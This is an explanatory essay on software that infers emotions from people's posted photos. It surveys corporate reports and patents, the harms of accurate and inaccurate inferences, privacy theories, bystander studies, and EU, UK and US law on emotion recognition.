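Microsoft withdrew the emotion scores from its Azure Face service in June 2022. It said that experts didn't agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences from faces might not hold across regions, groups and uses, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. It also withdrew several other outputs, including age, gender and smile scores. New customers lost access to these features at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them.

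Despite Microsoft's decision, Amazon's and Google's image services still return emotion labels. The start-up Imentiv AI offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, according to *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (The Irish Times, 2026). None of these is a ready-made service for profiling people from their posted photos, but a developer could build one with Amazon's or Google's tools.

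### The Facebook document about teenagers

In May 2017, *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (The Australian, 2017) reported on a confidential 23-page document by two of Facebook's Australian executives. The document included a presentation for one of Australia's four biggest banks and covered 6.4 million high-school students, tertiary students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that Facebook could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless" by monitoring their posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity in real time.

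Photos were therefore among the inputs, but The Australian's report doesn't mention any scoring of facial expressions. Its example of image recognition is how people depict moments such as meal times. HuffPost's claim that the software could "glean uncomfortable insights about users" from their photos goes well beyond that example. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* attributes the mood detection to algorithms that analyse what young people post and whom they interact with.

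Facebook first apologised and told The Australian that it had opened an investigation. It then published *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, in which it called the article's premise misleading and denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It added that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, had never been used to target adverts and had not gone through the company's usual review process.

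If that is right, the bank received statistics about groups, not emotional profiles of individual teenagers. But Facebook would first have to classify individual posts or users to count how many young people express stress, so reporting only totals to the bank would not necessarily limit what Facebook itself could learn about one teenager.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director whom Facebook fired in 2017, gave the US Senate a very different account in 2025. *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports her testimony that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. She suggested that advertisers might see a girl deleting a selfie as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Software could detect that moment from the deletion alone, without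 analysing her face.

Wynn-Williams (2025) told the Senate in written answers that Meta, Facebook's parent company, analyses data including uploaded photos, deleted posts, private conversations and comments to understand a person's emotional state. She doesn't mention facial expressions in that list. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has dismissed her memoir as a mix of old and false claims. Her testimony and Facebook's statement conflict on whether advertisers could use teenagers' moods, but neither is evidence that Facebook inferred those moods from faces.

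### Patents and plans

A company can patent an invention without ever building it, so a patent shows what interested the company and not what it does with anyone's photos. The closest match to an emotional profile built from personal photos is *Generating a mood log based on user images* (Chang, 2018), a patent held by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The system works as follows:

1. When someone takes a picture in the app, the program uses facial recognition to check whether it shows the user's face. If it doesn't, the program discards the picture.
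2. The program marks points on the mouth, eyes and eyebrows, and finds the closest match in a database of expressions.
3. It stores a mood and an intensity, such as happiness at level 2, and can draw a timeline for the week or month.
4. If the user hasn't taken a picture for a while, it can ask for one.

The user can otherwise carry on "without concern for the mood log system". The program can also link each mood to the person the user was in contact with at the time. If the user's average mood during contact with someone is "happy level 3", the program classifies that person as a friend, and if it is "sad level 1", as a stranger. By this rule, someone who comforts the user through a bereavement could be classified as a stranger.

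Chang writes that the system can judge users' emotions more accurately than they can, and that a bigger smile indicates more happiness. Chang treats the displayed expression as the felt emotion, and trusts the software over the only person who experienced it.

A second Snap patent, *Determining a mood for a group* (Chang, 2018), describes a program that combines faces in messages with each phone's location to estimate the mood of a crowd. The program can break down the results by demographic group and send the overall mood to the event's host. Snap obtained another patent under the same title in March 2025 (Chang, 2025).

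Most other filings involve cameras or microphones, not posted photos. Microsoft's *Targeting Advertisements Based on Emotion* (2012) describes a system that assigns emotional states to users based on their online activity and picks the most profitable adverts that suit them. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft Files Biometric Emotion Monitoring Patent*, the system's sources include Facebook status updates and facial expressions in video conversations. *Zuck hearts Orwell with Facebook webcam spying patent* (SiliconANGLE, 2017) describes a Facebook filing for software that would watch users through their cameras and adjust content and adverts to their expressions.

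The Irish Times lists more recent patent filings from Microsoft on expressions and body language in meetings, and from Amazon and Nvidia on emotions in voices. It also reports that Meta has patented a wearable device that analyses the wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings, although *Meta’s Social Media Empire Is Under Siege* (Gil, 2026) describes this as a patent application. The Irish Times notes that most patents never become products.

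It also describes a plan by the office company WeWork to track moods in its buildings with cameras and listening devices. WeWork had a prototype, but an uncomfortable smile could get a high score, and the company never carried out the plan.

### What is merely possible

A company could technically scrape millions of accounts, match the faces, score their expressions with free software and sell a mood history for each person. There seems to be no good public evidence that anyone sells such a product. A private individual could also compile a friend's mood history by giving the friend's photos to a vision-language model, and nobody else would know.

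The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because profiling from photos happens on the profiler's computers, and an applicant who doesn't get an interview can't tell if a mood score was the reason. But companies that already have people's messages, searches and purchases may have little use for mood scores from posed smiles.

### Harm from wrong inferences and from right ones

Emotion-reading software harms some people by misreading them and others by reading them correctly. Making it more accurate would reduce the harm from misreadings but could increase the harm from correct readings. *Data subjects' perspectives on emotion artificial intelligence use in the workplace* (2023), a study of how people expect such software to affect them at work, concludes that some harms would persist even if the software were accurate and unbiased.

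**Hiring.** An employer who screens applicants' photos might reject someone who smiles with her mouth closed because the software scores her as unfriendly. If the software misreads some racial groups more often than others, those groups bear most of the unfairness. Accurate software could also do harm by revealing things that are none of the employer's business, such as that an applicant has been miserable since his father died.

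The evidence on hiring comes from job interviews, not posted photos. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* describes research with 14 American job seekers who had been through interviews that used emotion-reading software. They worried that women would be expected to smile more, that companies would sell or leak the results, and that applicants would have to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that automated interviews have become so common in South Korea that job coaches often have clients practise for them. Such coaching would make applicants' expressions even less informative about their feelings.

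Employers could also use emotion scores on people they have already hired. The Daily Upside's *Snap patent brings emotion detection to workplace surveillance* describes a Snap filing for software that records signs of tiredness, stress or a "negative attitude to work" in an employee's file. Snap noted that employers could use these records to decide whom to lay off or promote.

An insurer could treat smiling photos as evidence that someone isn't ill. In 2009 a Quebec woman on sick leave for depression told CBC News that the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits, citing Facebook photos of her enjoying herself, including on a beach holiday. Manulife replied that it would not end a valid claim solely because of information on websites such as Facebook. People apparently looked at these photos without emotion software, but a program could make the same weak inference about every claimant.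 A correct inference could also do harm if an insurer used signs of depression to raise premiums for someone who had never sought treatment.

**Advertising** is different because wrong inferences do little damage. If a cheerful teenager gets an advert meant for an insecure one, the advertiser has mostly wasted money. A correct inference is worse if it helps a company reach a teenager when she feels worthless, which is what Wynn-Williams alleges happened. Some of the 13 American social media users Andalibi and Buss interviewed for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* feared that companies could use their emotions to manipulate what they buy.

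**Policing.** Andalibi and Buss mention that Russian officials used video analysis at the Sochi Olympics to pick out agitated spectators. That was live video, and there is less evidence of police scoring emotions in posted photos. If police did score them, a squint or a joke face could make someone look threatening. Even a correct label of "angry" on a protester's selfie would be a poor reason for suspicion, because most angry people don't commit crimes.

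**Personal relationships.** A jealous boyfriend might ask a chatbot whether his girlfriend looks happier in photos with a colleague than in photos with him. He may accuse her of feelings she doesn't have if the answer is wrong, or learn something she chose not to tell him if it is right. Parents who scan a teenager's account for signs of depression may have better motives, but they also risk false alarms and could find out things the teenager wasn't ready to discuss.

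Just knowing that such software is in use can change how people behave. Many participants in Andalibi and Buss's study said they would post less, write more vaguely or leave a site if they knew it was inferring their emotions. One feared that everyone online would become "super fake". Four of the 13 weren't entirely uncomfortable with the idea, and people may not do what they tell an interviewer they would do. But if users did hide their feelings, they would lose some of the support that friends give when they know someone is having a bad time.

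## What do people agree to when they post a photo?

The main privacy argument against inferring emotions from posted photos is that it creates information people never chose to share. Suppose the woman from the beach posts a photo of herself smiling at a friend's wedding. Her followers can see where she was and what her face looked like, but she hasn't told them how she felt. If a company scores the photo and stores "low mood" next to her name, it has created a record of her feelings that she didn't provide.

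The company might reply that she accepted the website's terms. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects that such agreements assume people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree. Someone who posted a wedding photo in 2012 could hardly have known that strangers could one day ask a chatbot about it. Whether her agreement counts as legal consent is a separate question.

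### Five elements of one wedding photo

Nissenbaum's alternative is the theory of contextual integrity, which she applied to public surveillance in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It may now be the dominant theory of privacy among law and computer science scholars who work on policy, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, people keep their privacy even when information about them is shared, as long as it moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting. A patient keeps her privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but loses it if the doctor passes them on to her employer.

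Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines these norms by five elements. All five can change when somebody scores the wedding photo:

| Element | Posting the photo | Selling an emotional profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The company that scored her photo |
| Recipient | Her followers | An advertiser or employer |
| Subject | Everyone in the picture | One named person, possibly the wrong one |
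| Type of information | A picture of people at a wedding | A claim about someone's emotions |
| Terms of transmission | Followers can look, comment and ask her about it | The buyer pays, and nobody tells her |

Calling the photo "public" leaves out most of the information in this table. Nissenbaum compares ten people who each glimpse your shopping on a different day with one company that records all ten trips. She also points out that people in the street can see who is looking at them, but people on camera can't. The woman could see the wedding guests watching her face.

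The type of information matters most here. Nissenbaum's best-known example is the American retailer Target, which inferred from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold purchase records, they may also hold whatever they can infer from them. Nissenbaum thinks the norms for information about pregnancy should apply to such an inference, and that they might even justify tighter limits on the purchase records. By the same reasoning, a "low mood" label should follow the norms for asking about someone's state of mind, which are much stricter than those for looking at wedding pictures.

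How much new information the software produces depends on what it describes. "Lip corners raised" describes the displayed expression, which any follower can see. A label for perceived emotion adds little, because most followers would also say the person looks happy. A label for felt emotion adds much more, especially if the person was smiling to hide a breakup. The privacy argument is therefore strongest against labels for felt emotion, which the software is least able to support.

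Nissenbaum accepts that some new flows of information are beneficial even if they break a norm. To judge such a flow, she would weigh the interests of the people affected, wider values such as freedom of thought, and the purposes of the setting. She is also increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth element, use, because the same score could be used to sort a photo album or set an insurance premium.

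### The case for free interpretation

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith sends Tom, a doctor, pictures of himself on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work, which Smith didn't realise the pictures would reveal. Each step was legitimate, so Mainz can't see where a violation could have come from. He applies the same reasoning to a data scientist whose program predicts a neighbour's vote from the make of his truck.

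Mainz is replying to the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think people give up their privacy over an inferred fact only if they meant to make that fact public. They imagine an actress who posts her DNA online to support research, unaware that it reveals a genetic disorder. They think a researcher who works this out violates her privacy. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it just by deducing the disorder from stories she told him at a party.

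Mainz thinks this asks far too much of people. If the data scientist knew he couldn't help inferring his neighbour's politics, he would have to cover his ears whenever the neighbour talked about his truck. At the wedding, a perceptive guest might have to look away from the woman in case he noticed she was unhappy. People read faces all the time, and it would be hard to be a good friend without doing so.

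This argument is persuasive about the guest but less so about a company. Mainz's principle covers making an inference, not selling it or using it to turn down a job applicant. It also applies only to information obtained legitimately, and Mainz is willing to concede that companies obtain much of the personal information they hold illegitimately.

Defenders of privacy can also point to scale, permanence and automation. Scale is the weakest argument by itself. For example, ranking tourist attractions by how happy visitors look involves analyzing a huge number of faces, but it doesn't require a record of any one visitor's mood.

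A better answer is that a stored label lasts. The guest's impression will fade, and the woman can correct it in conversation, but the label can reach people who have never met her or seen the photo. It is also harder to correct, because she may not know that a program has analyzed her photo. One person Andalibi and Buss interviewed disliked the idea of social media trying to understand them as a person would, because they couldn't control the result.

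These answers do little to protect a woman whose former boyfriend asks a chatbot about one of her photos and doesn't save the reply. If he had asked a mutual friend instead, the friend might have refused or told her, and the photo wouldn't have gone to the chatbot's provider.

Inference can also help someone in distress. A friend who notices a sad face in a photo and phones is acting as people expect friends to act, so contextual integrity gives no reason to object. Nissenbaum also accepts that the purposes of healthcare can sometimes override a patient's wishes, for example when public health officials need information to stop a disease from spreading.

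A social network might use the same argument to justify screening everyone's photos for depression. But at the accuracy reported so far, most of the people flagged wouldn't be depressed. Nissenbaum also warns that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them. The case for helping people is much stronger when they have signed up for the service.

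### What users say

Andalibi and Buss's interviews took place in the summer of 2019. Grill and Andalibi (2022) appear to have analysed the same 13 interviews in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. All participants had posted about both good and bad experiences in the previous year. In interviews lasting 77 to 120 minutes, they imagined that a social network had inferred their emotions from such posts.

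Participants considered emotions more personal than other data, and one compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Some objected to having their emotions inferred for any purpose. Another participant worried mainly about predictions reaching somebody with "direct power over me". Some thought predicting their future emotions was worse than detecting their current ones.

Several people found accurate inferences more threatening than inaccurate ones. One said, "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," but found accurate recognition "bizarre". Another feared that people would trust an accurate prediction so much that they would start to feel the predicted emotions. This seemed especially bad for young people still learning to understand their emotions.

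Some participants disagreed. One mother generally preferred correct inferences, because a program that took a sarcastic post about her child literally might label her a bad parent. Another doubted that software could interpret her pictures at all, since people "brand themselves" on social media.

These interviews help explain people's reasons, but they can't be used to estimate how common each view is. Only one participant was a man, most had been to college, and the scenarios concerned posts in general rather than photos. Andalibi and Buss also cite a British national survey by the researcher McStay on emotion recognition in several settings, including social media. It found that 50.6 per cent of people were uncomfortable with the technology, 30.6 per cent were comfortable if the results were anonymous, and 8.2 per cent were comfortable even if the results were linked to them, as an emotional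 profile requires.

Both sets of answers date from before people could upload a photo to a chatbot and ask about it, and attitudes may have changed since. More recently, in 2024, some MoodCapture participants reported discomfort, but with photos that an app took automatically, and people who hated that idea presumably never enrolled.

### People who never posted

A photo can include people who didn't post it and may not know it exists, such as a waiter in the background of a wedding picture. In *Everyone’s Privacy Matters!*, Niu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such bystanders appear in photos on Twitter, now X. They sampled users over two days in July 2021 and collected up to 50 recent images from each of 6,423 accounts. After removing celebrities and pictures without faces, they had 27,800 images from 3,036 users. A program then classified each of the 83,782 faces as a subject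 of the photo or a bystander.

About 26 per cent of the images included at least one bystander. Only 16 per cent showed the account holder alone, probably an underestimate because the program could recognise account holders only if their profile pictures showed their faces.

Hardly anyone hid other people's faces. Users left 99.64 per cent of bystanders and 98.76 per cent of friends unmasked. Of the 2,068 users who posted photos with bystanders in them, only 38 had hidden any bystander's face. Yet in a 2016 survey that Niu and colleagues cite, more than 95 per cent of participants said bystanders' privacy needs deserved consideration.

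The researchers examined 200 images with bystanders and found four kinds:

- People who didn't know about the photo, such as passers-by.
- People who seemed unwilling to be in it.
- People such as restaurant staff, who know that customers may photograph them but have little say in the matter.
- People with some access to the camera, such as the photographer's family.

The waiter belongs with the restaurant staff. He could object to the photo, but he might annoy a customer by doing so.

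Friends are easier to profile than bystanders because they appear repeatedly in the same person's photos, often with tags. A bystander rarely appears more than once, so a profiler would usually get a single emotion score and no name. A profiler could compile a history of someone's moods from other people's photos, even if that person has never had an account.

Children have even less control. Nissenbaum notes that a norm can require a parent's consent instead of the subject's, but here the parent is often the person posting. The little girl at the wedding may have hundreds of pictures online before she is old enough to object. Her parents can agree to show her face to relatives, but it is much less clear that they can agree to a record of her childhood moods on behalf of the adult she will become.

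People whose pictures ended up in training collections such as *AffectNet* didn't choose to take part either. The emotion labels were for training software, not profiling anyone, so the harm to each person may be small. But deleting the original photo later doesn't remove the copies in the collection or undo what a model has already learned from them.

### More accurate and more intrusive

As accuracy rises, less of the harm comes from false labels and more from true ones. In the earlier screening example, with 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity, the program wrongly flags 270 of the 1,000 people and correctly flags 70. If both figures rise to 95 per cent, it wrongly flags 45 and correctly flags 95.

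The flags also become more believable, because the share that are correct rises from 21 to 68 per cent. Someone who doesn't want to discuss their depression can plausibly say the weaker program is usually wrong, but an employer or relative is less likely to accept that answer about the better one. This may be part of why some of the interviewees preferred inaccurate software.

However, inaccuracy protects people only if those who use the labels know how unreliable they are. A false label can lose someone a job just as easily as a true one. Mainz finds it strange to call a false belief about someone a violation of their privacy, but the person faces the same consequences whatever we call it.

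People may also be unable to prove a label wrong. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) explains that anyone who wants a company to correct their data under European law must provide objectively verifiable evidence. That is easy for a date of birth but not for a feeling. If the record describes the woman as sad at the wedding and she says she was happy, she has no document to prove it. She may not even know the record exists, because companies often treat inferred data as trade secrets.

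### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, would make companies justify such inferences in advance. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which either invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but still influence important decisions. Before drawing them on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

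1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

Suppose an employer wants to score applicants' wedding photos. On current evidence, it couldn't show that the scores reliably measure what applicants felt. Even with a perfect model, it would still have to explain why it was looking at wedding photos and what an applicant's mood had to do with the job. The proposal therefore helps resolve the accuracy dilemma, because better software doesn't make either explanation easier.

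Mainz raises the philosophical objection that if inferring something from legitimately obtained information violates no right, privacy is a weak basis for restricting it. He notes that his principle bears directly on this legal debate. Wachter and Mittelstadt could reply that their main concern is how inferences affect people's reputations and the decisions others make about them, which his principle doesn't cover.

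Häuselmann and Custers's point about proof suggests that the right to challenge an inference would be weak for emotions, so justifying the inference in advance matters more. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect their proposal to conflict with trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They don't want companies to decide alone whether an inference is worth the damage to privacy, so someone else would have to check.

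*How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* (Ohm, 2021) discusses a broader problem raised by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, which is that it is hard to prevent harmful inferences while allowing scientific ones. If the right applied only to high-risk inferences made on a large scale, it would leave room for exploratory research but would not cover small-scale uses, such as the former boyfriend's use of a chatbot.

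### What one person can do

Not posting a photo is the surest protection, but someone else may still post it. It also means giving something up. One of Andalibi and Buss's participants said she had too many friends on Facebook to leave. A private account keeps most strangers out, but the social network still has the photo and any follower can copy it. The woman could ask friends not to tag her, which would remove the easiest link between her face and her name, but face recognition could restore it.

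Deleting a photo prevents new copies from being made from that page, but it doesn't remove existing copies or a mood score stored separately. Deletion is therefore most useful soon after posting, when people are least likely to have second thoughts.

Covering a face with a sticker hides the expression, so an ordinary expression model has nothing to score. Few people do this; only 573 of the 83,782 faces in Niu and colleagues' collection were fully hidden. A vision-language model can still use the caption, and a test with covered faces by She and colleagues suggested that it can also use cues such as confetti and posture.

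A subtler method changes the pixels so slightly that people don't notice but a model misreads the face. If x is the original photo and L is the model's error when the correct label is "happiness", a simple version computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The last term shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, and ε sets the size of the change. When ε is 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no pixel value changes by more than 4.

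This can work well against the model used to calculate the changes, but the woman doesn't know which model a stranger will use, and a change designed for one may not fool another. Resizing or compressing the photo can also weaken the effect. Even if the change works, the model may label her smile as contempt instead of happiness. That would replace an intrusive label with a false one, and she couldn't check which label the stranger got.

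On-device processing helps people who want an app to analyse their faces without handing over the pictures. Islam and Bae's FacePsy app extracts facial measurements on the phone and discards the images within about ten seconds. This greatly reduces the risk of leaked photos but doesn't protect pictures already online. The app also sends the measurements used to infer the person's mood, including smiles and action units, to the researchers' server.

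## What does the law allow?

Suppose a company copies public posts from a social network, scores the faces with an expression model and stores a mood next to each account name. Its files list the woman from the beach as "low mood since March", though she has never heard of the company. Whether the company has broken the law depends on where she lives and partly on details of the software that she cannot find out.

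### Data protection law in the European Union

If she lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to a company based elsewhere, because the company monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A photo of her face on an account in her own name qualifies, and so does the mood the company records for her, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments of someone are personal data.

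The GDPR requires the company to have one of six legal bases for what it does. Four don't apply, because the company has no contract with the woman, has no legal duty to score her, isn't protecting anyone's life and isn't carrying out a public task. She hasn't consented either, since accepting a social network's terms isn't an agreement with whoever copies its pages. The remaining basis is "legitimate interests", which the company can rely on if its interest is lawful, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the woman's own interests don't outweigh it.

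Making money can be a legitimate interest, as the Court accepted in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' details to sponsors. The other two conditions are harder to meet. A lot depends on what people can reasonably expect, and few people who post a beach photo expect a stranger to keep a record of their moods. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that scored emotions in recorded calls, even though the customers had phoned the bank themselves. The bank had relied on legitimate interests, but the authority found that it hadn't properly weighed them against its customers' rights.

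### When does a mood become sensitive data?

The GDPR has much stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Under the GDPR, a photo becomes biometric data only when technical processing makes it possible to identify the person uniquely. Biometric data enters the special category, which has stricter rules, only if identification is the purpose. An expression model analyses a face in detail, but a score such as "happiness 0.93" fits millions of people, so expression scoring by itself probably stays outside the special category. The stricter rules apply if a company uses face recognition to work out who in a group photo owns the account.

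Health data include anything that reveals information about someone's physical or mental health. The label "possible depression" surely counts, and "happy" at a wedding almost certainly doesn't. "Low mood since March" falls in between, and the Court of Justice has been widening the category.

Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests. Officials would have published parts of the declaration online, including his partner's name. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that the strict rules cover data from which a person can deduce a sensitive fact. A year later, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it added that the rules apply even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke*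 (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else.

None of these cases involved faces or emotions, but together they make it hard for the company to argue that its mood record is only a guess and therefore not health data. There must be a limit, since otherwise every holiday album would be health data, but the Court hasn't set one. Three months of "low mood" probably counts as health data, while a single smile score probably doesn't.

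The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, raised the same concern in a short paper, *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021). It warns that a history of someone's emotional states may reveal conditions such as depression, and that the information could reach employers or insurers. It adds that a correctly recognised emotion can still mislead, because the software can't tell what caused it, and that an old inference may no longer be true. The EDPS describes the paper as a factual account of the technology, not a policy position.

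The company might rely on the exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court held that users must have deliberately chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. The woman made that choice about her photo but not about her mood. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner who brought another case against Meta, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The Court held in 2024 that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation to show him personalised adverts.

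A company that sells mood scores inferred from photographs may also face the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the result. If an insurer relied as heavily on mood scores, the restrictions would apply to the company that produced them, even if the insurer made the final decision.

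### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the data. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the data doesn't have to be capable of identifying anyone. The company's expression scores can therefore count as emotion recognition even if they are outside the GDPR's special category.

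Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition. One of the guidelines' examples is a broadcaster that uses a device to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. It would be emotion recognition if the device were used to infer that a newsreader is happy. This distinction is close to the one between displayed expression and felt emotion.

It is less clear whether the rules cover perceived emotion. A developer probably couldn't avoid them by saying that the label "happy" means only that most people would call the face happy, because the European Commission also counts finding that someone is showing an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition. It does so to stop developers from avoiding the rules by choosing another word. Storing only "smiling: yes" would keep a smile detector outside the rules only until somebody used it to infer an emotion.

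The guidelines don't count software that analyses only written text as an emotion recognition system, so a program that infers mood from captions alone isn't one. The method in the Instagram study, which used colours and likes to look for depression, presumably isn't one either, since neither colours nor likes are biometric data. The GDPR would still apply to both methods.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and its provisions on emotion recognition start on different dates:

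| Provision | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Yes, since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on untargeted scraping for face recognition databases | Yes, since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | No, from 2 December 2027 |

The European Union's amending regulation added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it didn't change the two older bans in the table. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, reports that the Parliament and ministers formally adopted a delay in June. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists emotion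 recognition among the uses the delay covers.

The ban covers work and education, and it protects people applying for a job or to a school or university as well as employees and students. An employer who ran the company's software on applicants' holiday photos would break the law. The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow, and the European Commission doesn't accept general monitoring of stress at work as a safety measure.

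The ban doesn't protect customers, so it stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger but not its callers'. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program for transcribing meetings. The ban applies to selling and using AI systems, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover buying a finished mood score. That argument looks weak if the seller produced the score for recruitment.

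The ban on scraping applies to AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by gathering pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. According to the European Commission, a database counts if someone could use it to match faces, even if that isn't its only purpose. Posting a selfie doesn't amount to consent. If our company stores face templates to recognise the woman in her friends' photos, it is probably breaking this rule. Storing only account names and moods probably doesn't break it, although the GDPR still applies to the copying.

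Since August, the company has also had to inform the people whose emotions it analyses. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that this duty covers analysis after the event as well as in real time, and that people must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the system. Its examples are a pop-up before a computer game and a notice at the entrance to an exhibition room. Neither would work well for photos copied from the web. The company could message each account holder, but it couldn't reach the waiter in the background of a photo.

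Informing people doesn't make the analysis lawful, as the European Commission stresses. But it might end a business that depends on people not noticing the analysis. The police don't have to inform people when the law permits them to use such analysis to detect, prevent or investigate crimes.

Emotion recognition systems that aren't banned are classed as high-risk. From December 2027, their developers will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It isn't obvious how a developer could show that a system accurately infers what people feel from the photos they post, because almost nobody has tested this.

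The sixteen-month delay could keep some systems outside the rules for much longer. Under the European Union's amended text, the rules for high-risk systems apply to those already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. But a private company that launches software that infers mood in November 2027, and doesn't significantly change its design, could avoid the requirements for years.

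### The United Kingdom

The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, and the UK has no equivalent of its ban on inferring emotions at work. It does have its own version of the GDPR, with nearly the same definitions, so the company would face much the same questions about legitimate interests and health data.

In October 2022, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against using emotion analysis, which it said could discriminate against people. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said of products in this market, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The ICO also said it had not yet seen any emotion-reading technology that satisfied data protection law.

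The warning did not ban the practice, and the ICO's later guidance is less direct. Its 2024 guidance on biometric data is mainly about recognising people, and it treats such data as special category data only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. A company that only scores expressions therefore has some reason to think its data fall outside that category. In its 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics, however, the ICO promised to set a high bar for using AI to infer emotions from people's physical characteristics or behaviour.

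### Does an expression score use "face geometry"?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the woman's protection would depend largely on her state. Illinois has the best-known law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It requires companies to publish a biometric data policy and get written consent before collecting data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face geometry, as Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit* explains. People can sue without waiting for a regulator. According to Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, a company can owe $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. If our company had files on 100,000 Illinois residents and owed each $1,000, it would have to pay $100 million.

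Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to a "scan of hand or face geometry". Read literally, that describes how many expression models locate landmarks on a face. The law excludes photographs, but in 2017 a federal judge in Illinois rejected Google's argument that the exclusion also covered face scans made from photographs.

Courts disagree more about whether the scan must be able to identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued the company for analysing his face in photos his friends uploaded. Facebook had converted each face into a string of numbers called a face signature. A federal appeals court in California ruled against him because the signatures couldn't identify anyone. By that reasoning, a company that keeps only an emotion score, such as "happiness 0.93", has a good defence.

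The same year, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a BIPA suit to proceed against HireVue, whose video interview software had allegedly analysed applicants' facial expressions. The judge didn't decide at that early stage whether HireVue had broken the law. The California ruling doesn't bind the Illinois courts, so whether BIPA covers expression scoring is unsettled.

The largest current case about personal photos is against Apple. Its Photos app groups pictures by the people in them, and the plaintiffs allege that it does this by creating a faceprint of each person without the consent BIPA requires. On 5 June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed the case to continue as a class action, which could cover as many as 6.5 million people, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). At $5,000 per person, damages would total $32.5 billion.

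The judge hasn't decided that Apple broke the law. *1 Class, 2 Subclasses Certified In Apple Biometric Data Class Action Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports her finding that the court can decide for all class members at once whether Apple collected or possessed biometric data without the required written disclosures. Hunton's *BIPA Lawsuit Proceeds Against Apple in Federal Court* describes an earlier ruling in which she said it wasn't yet clear what data the software collected or whether BIPA covered that data.

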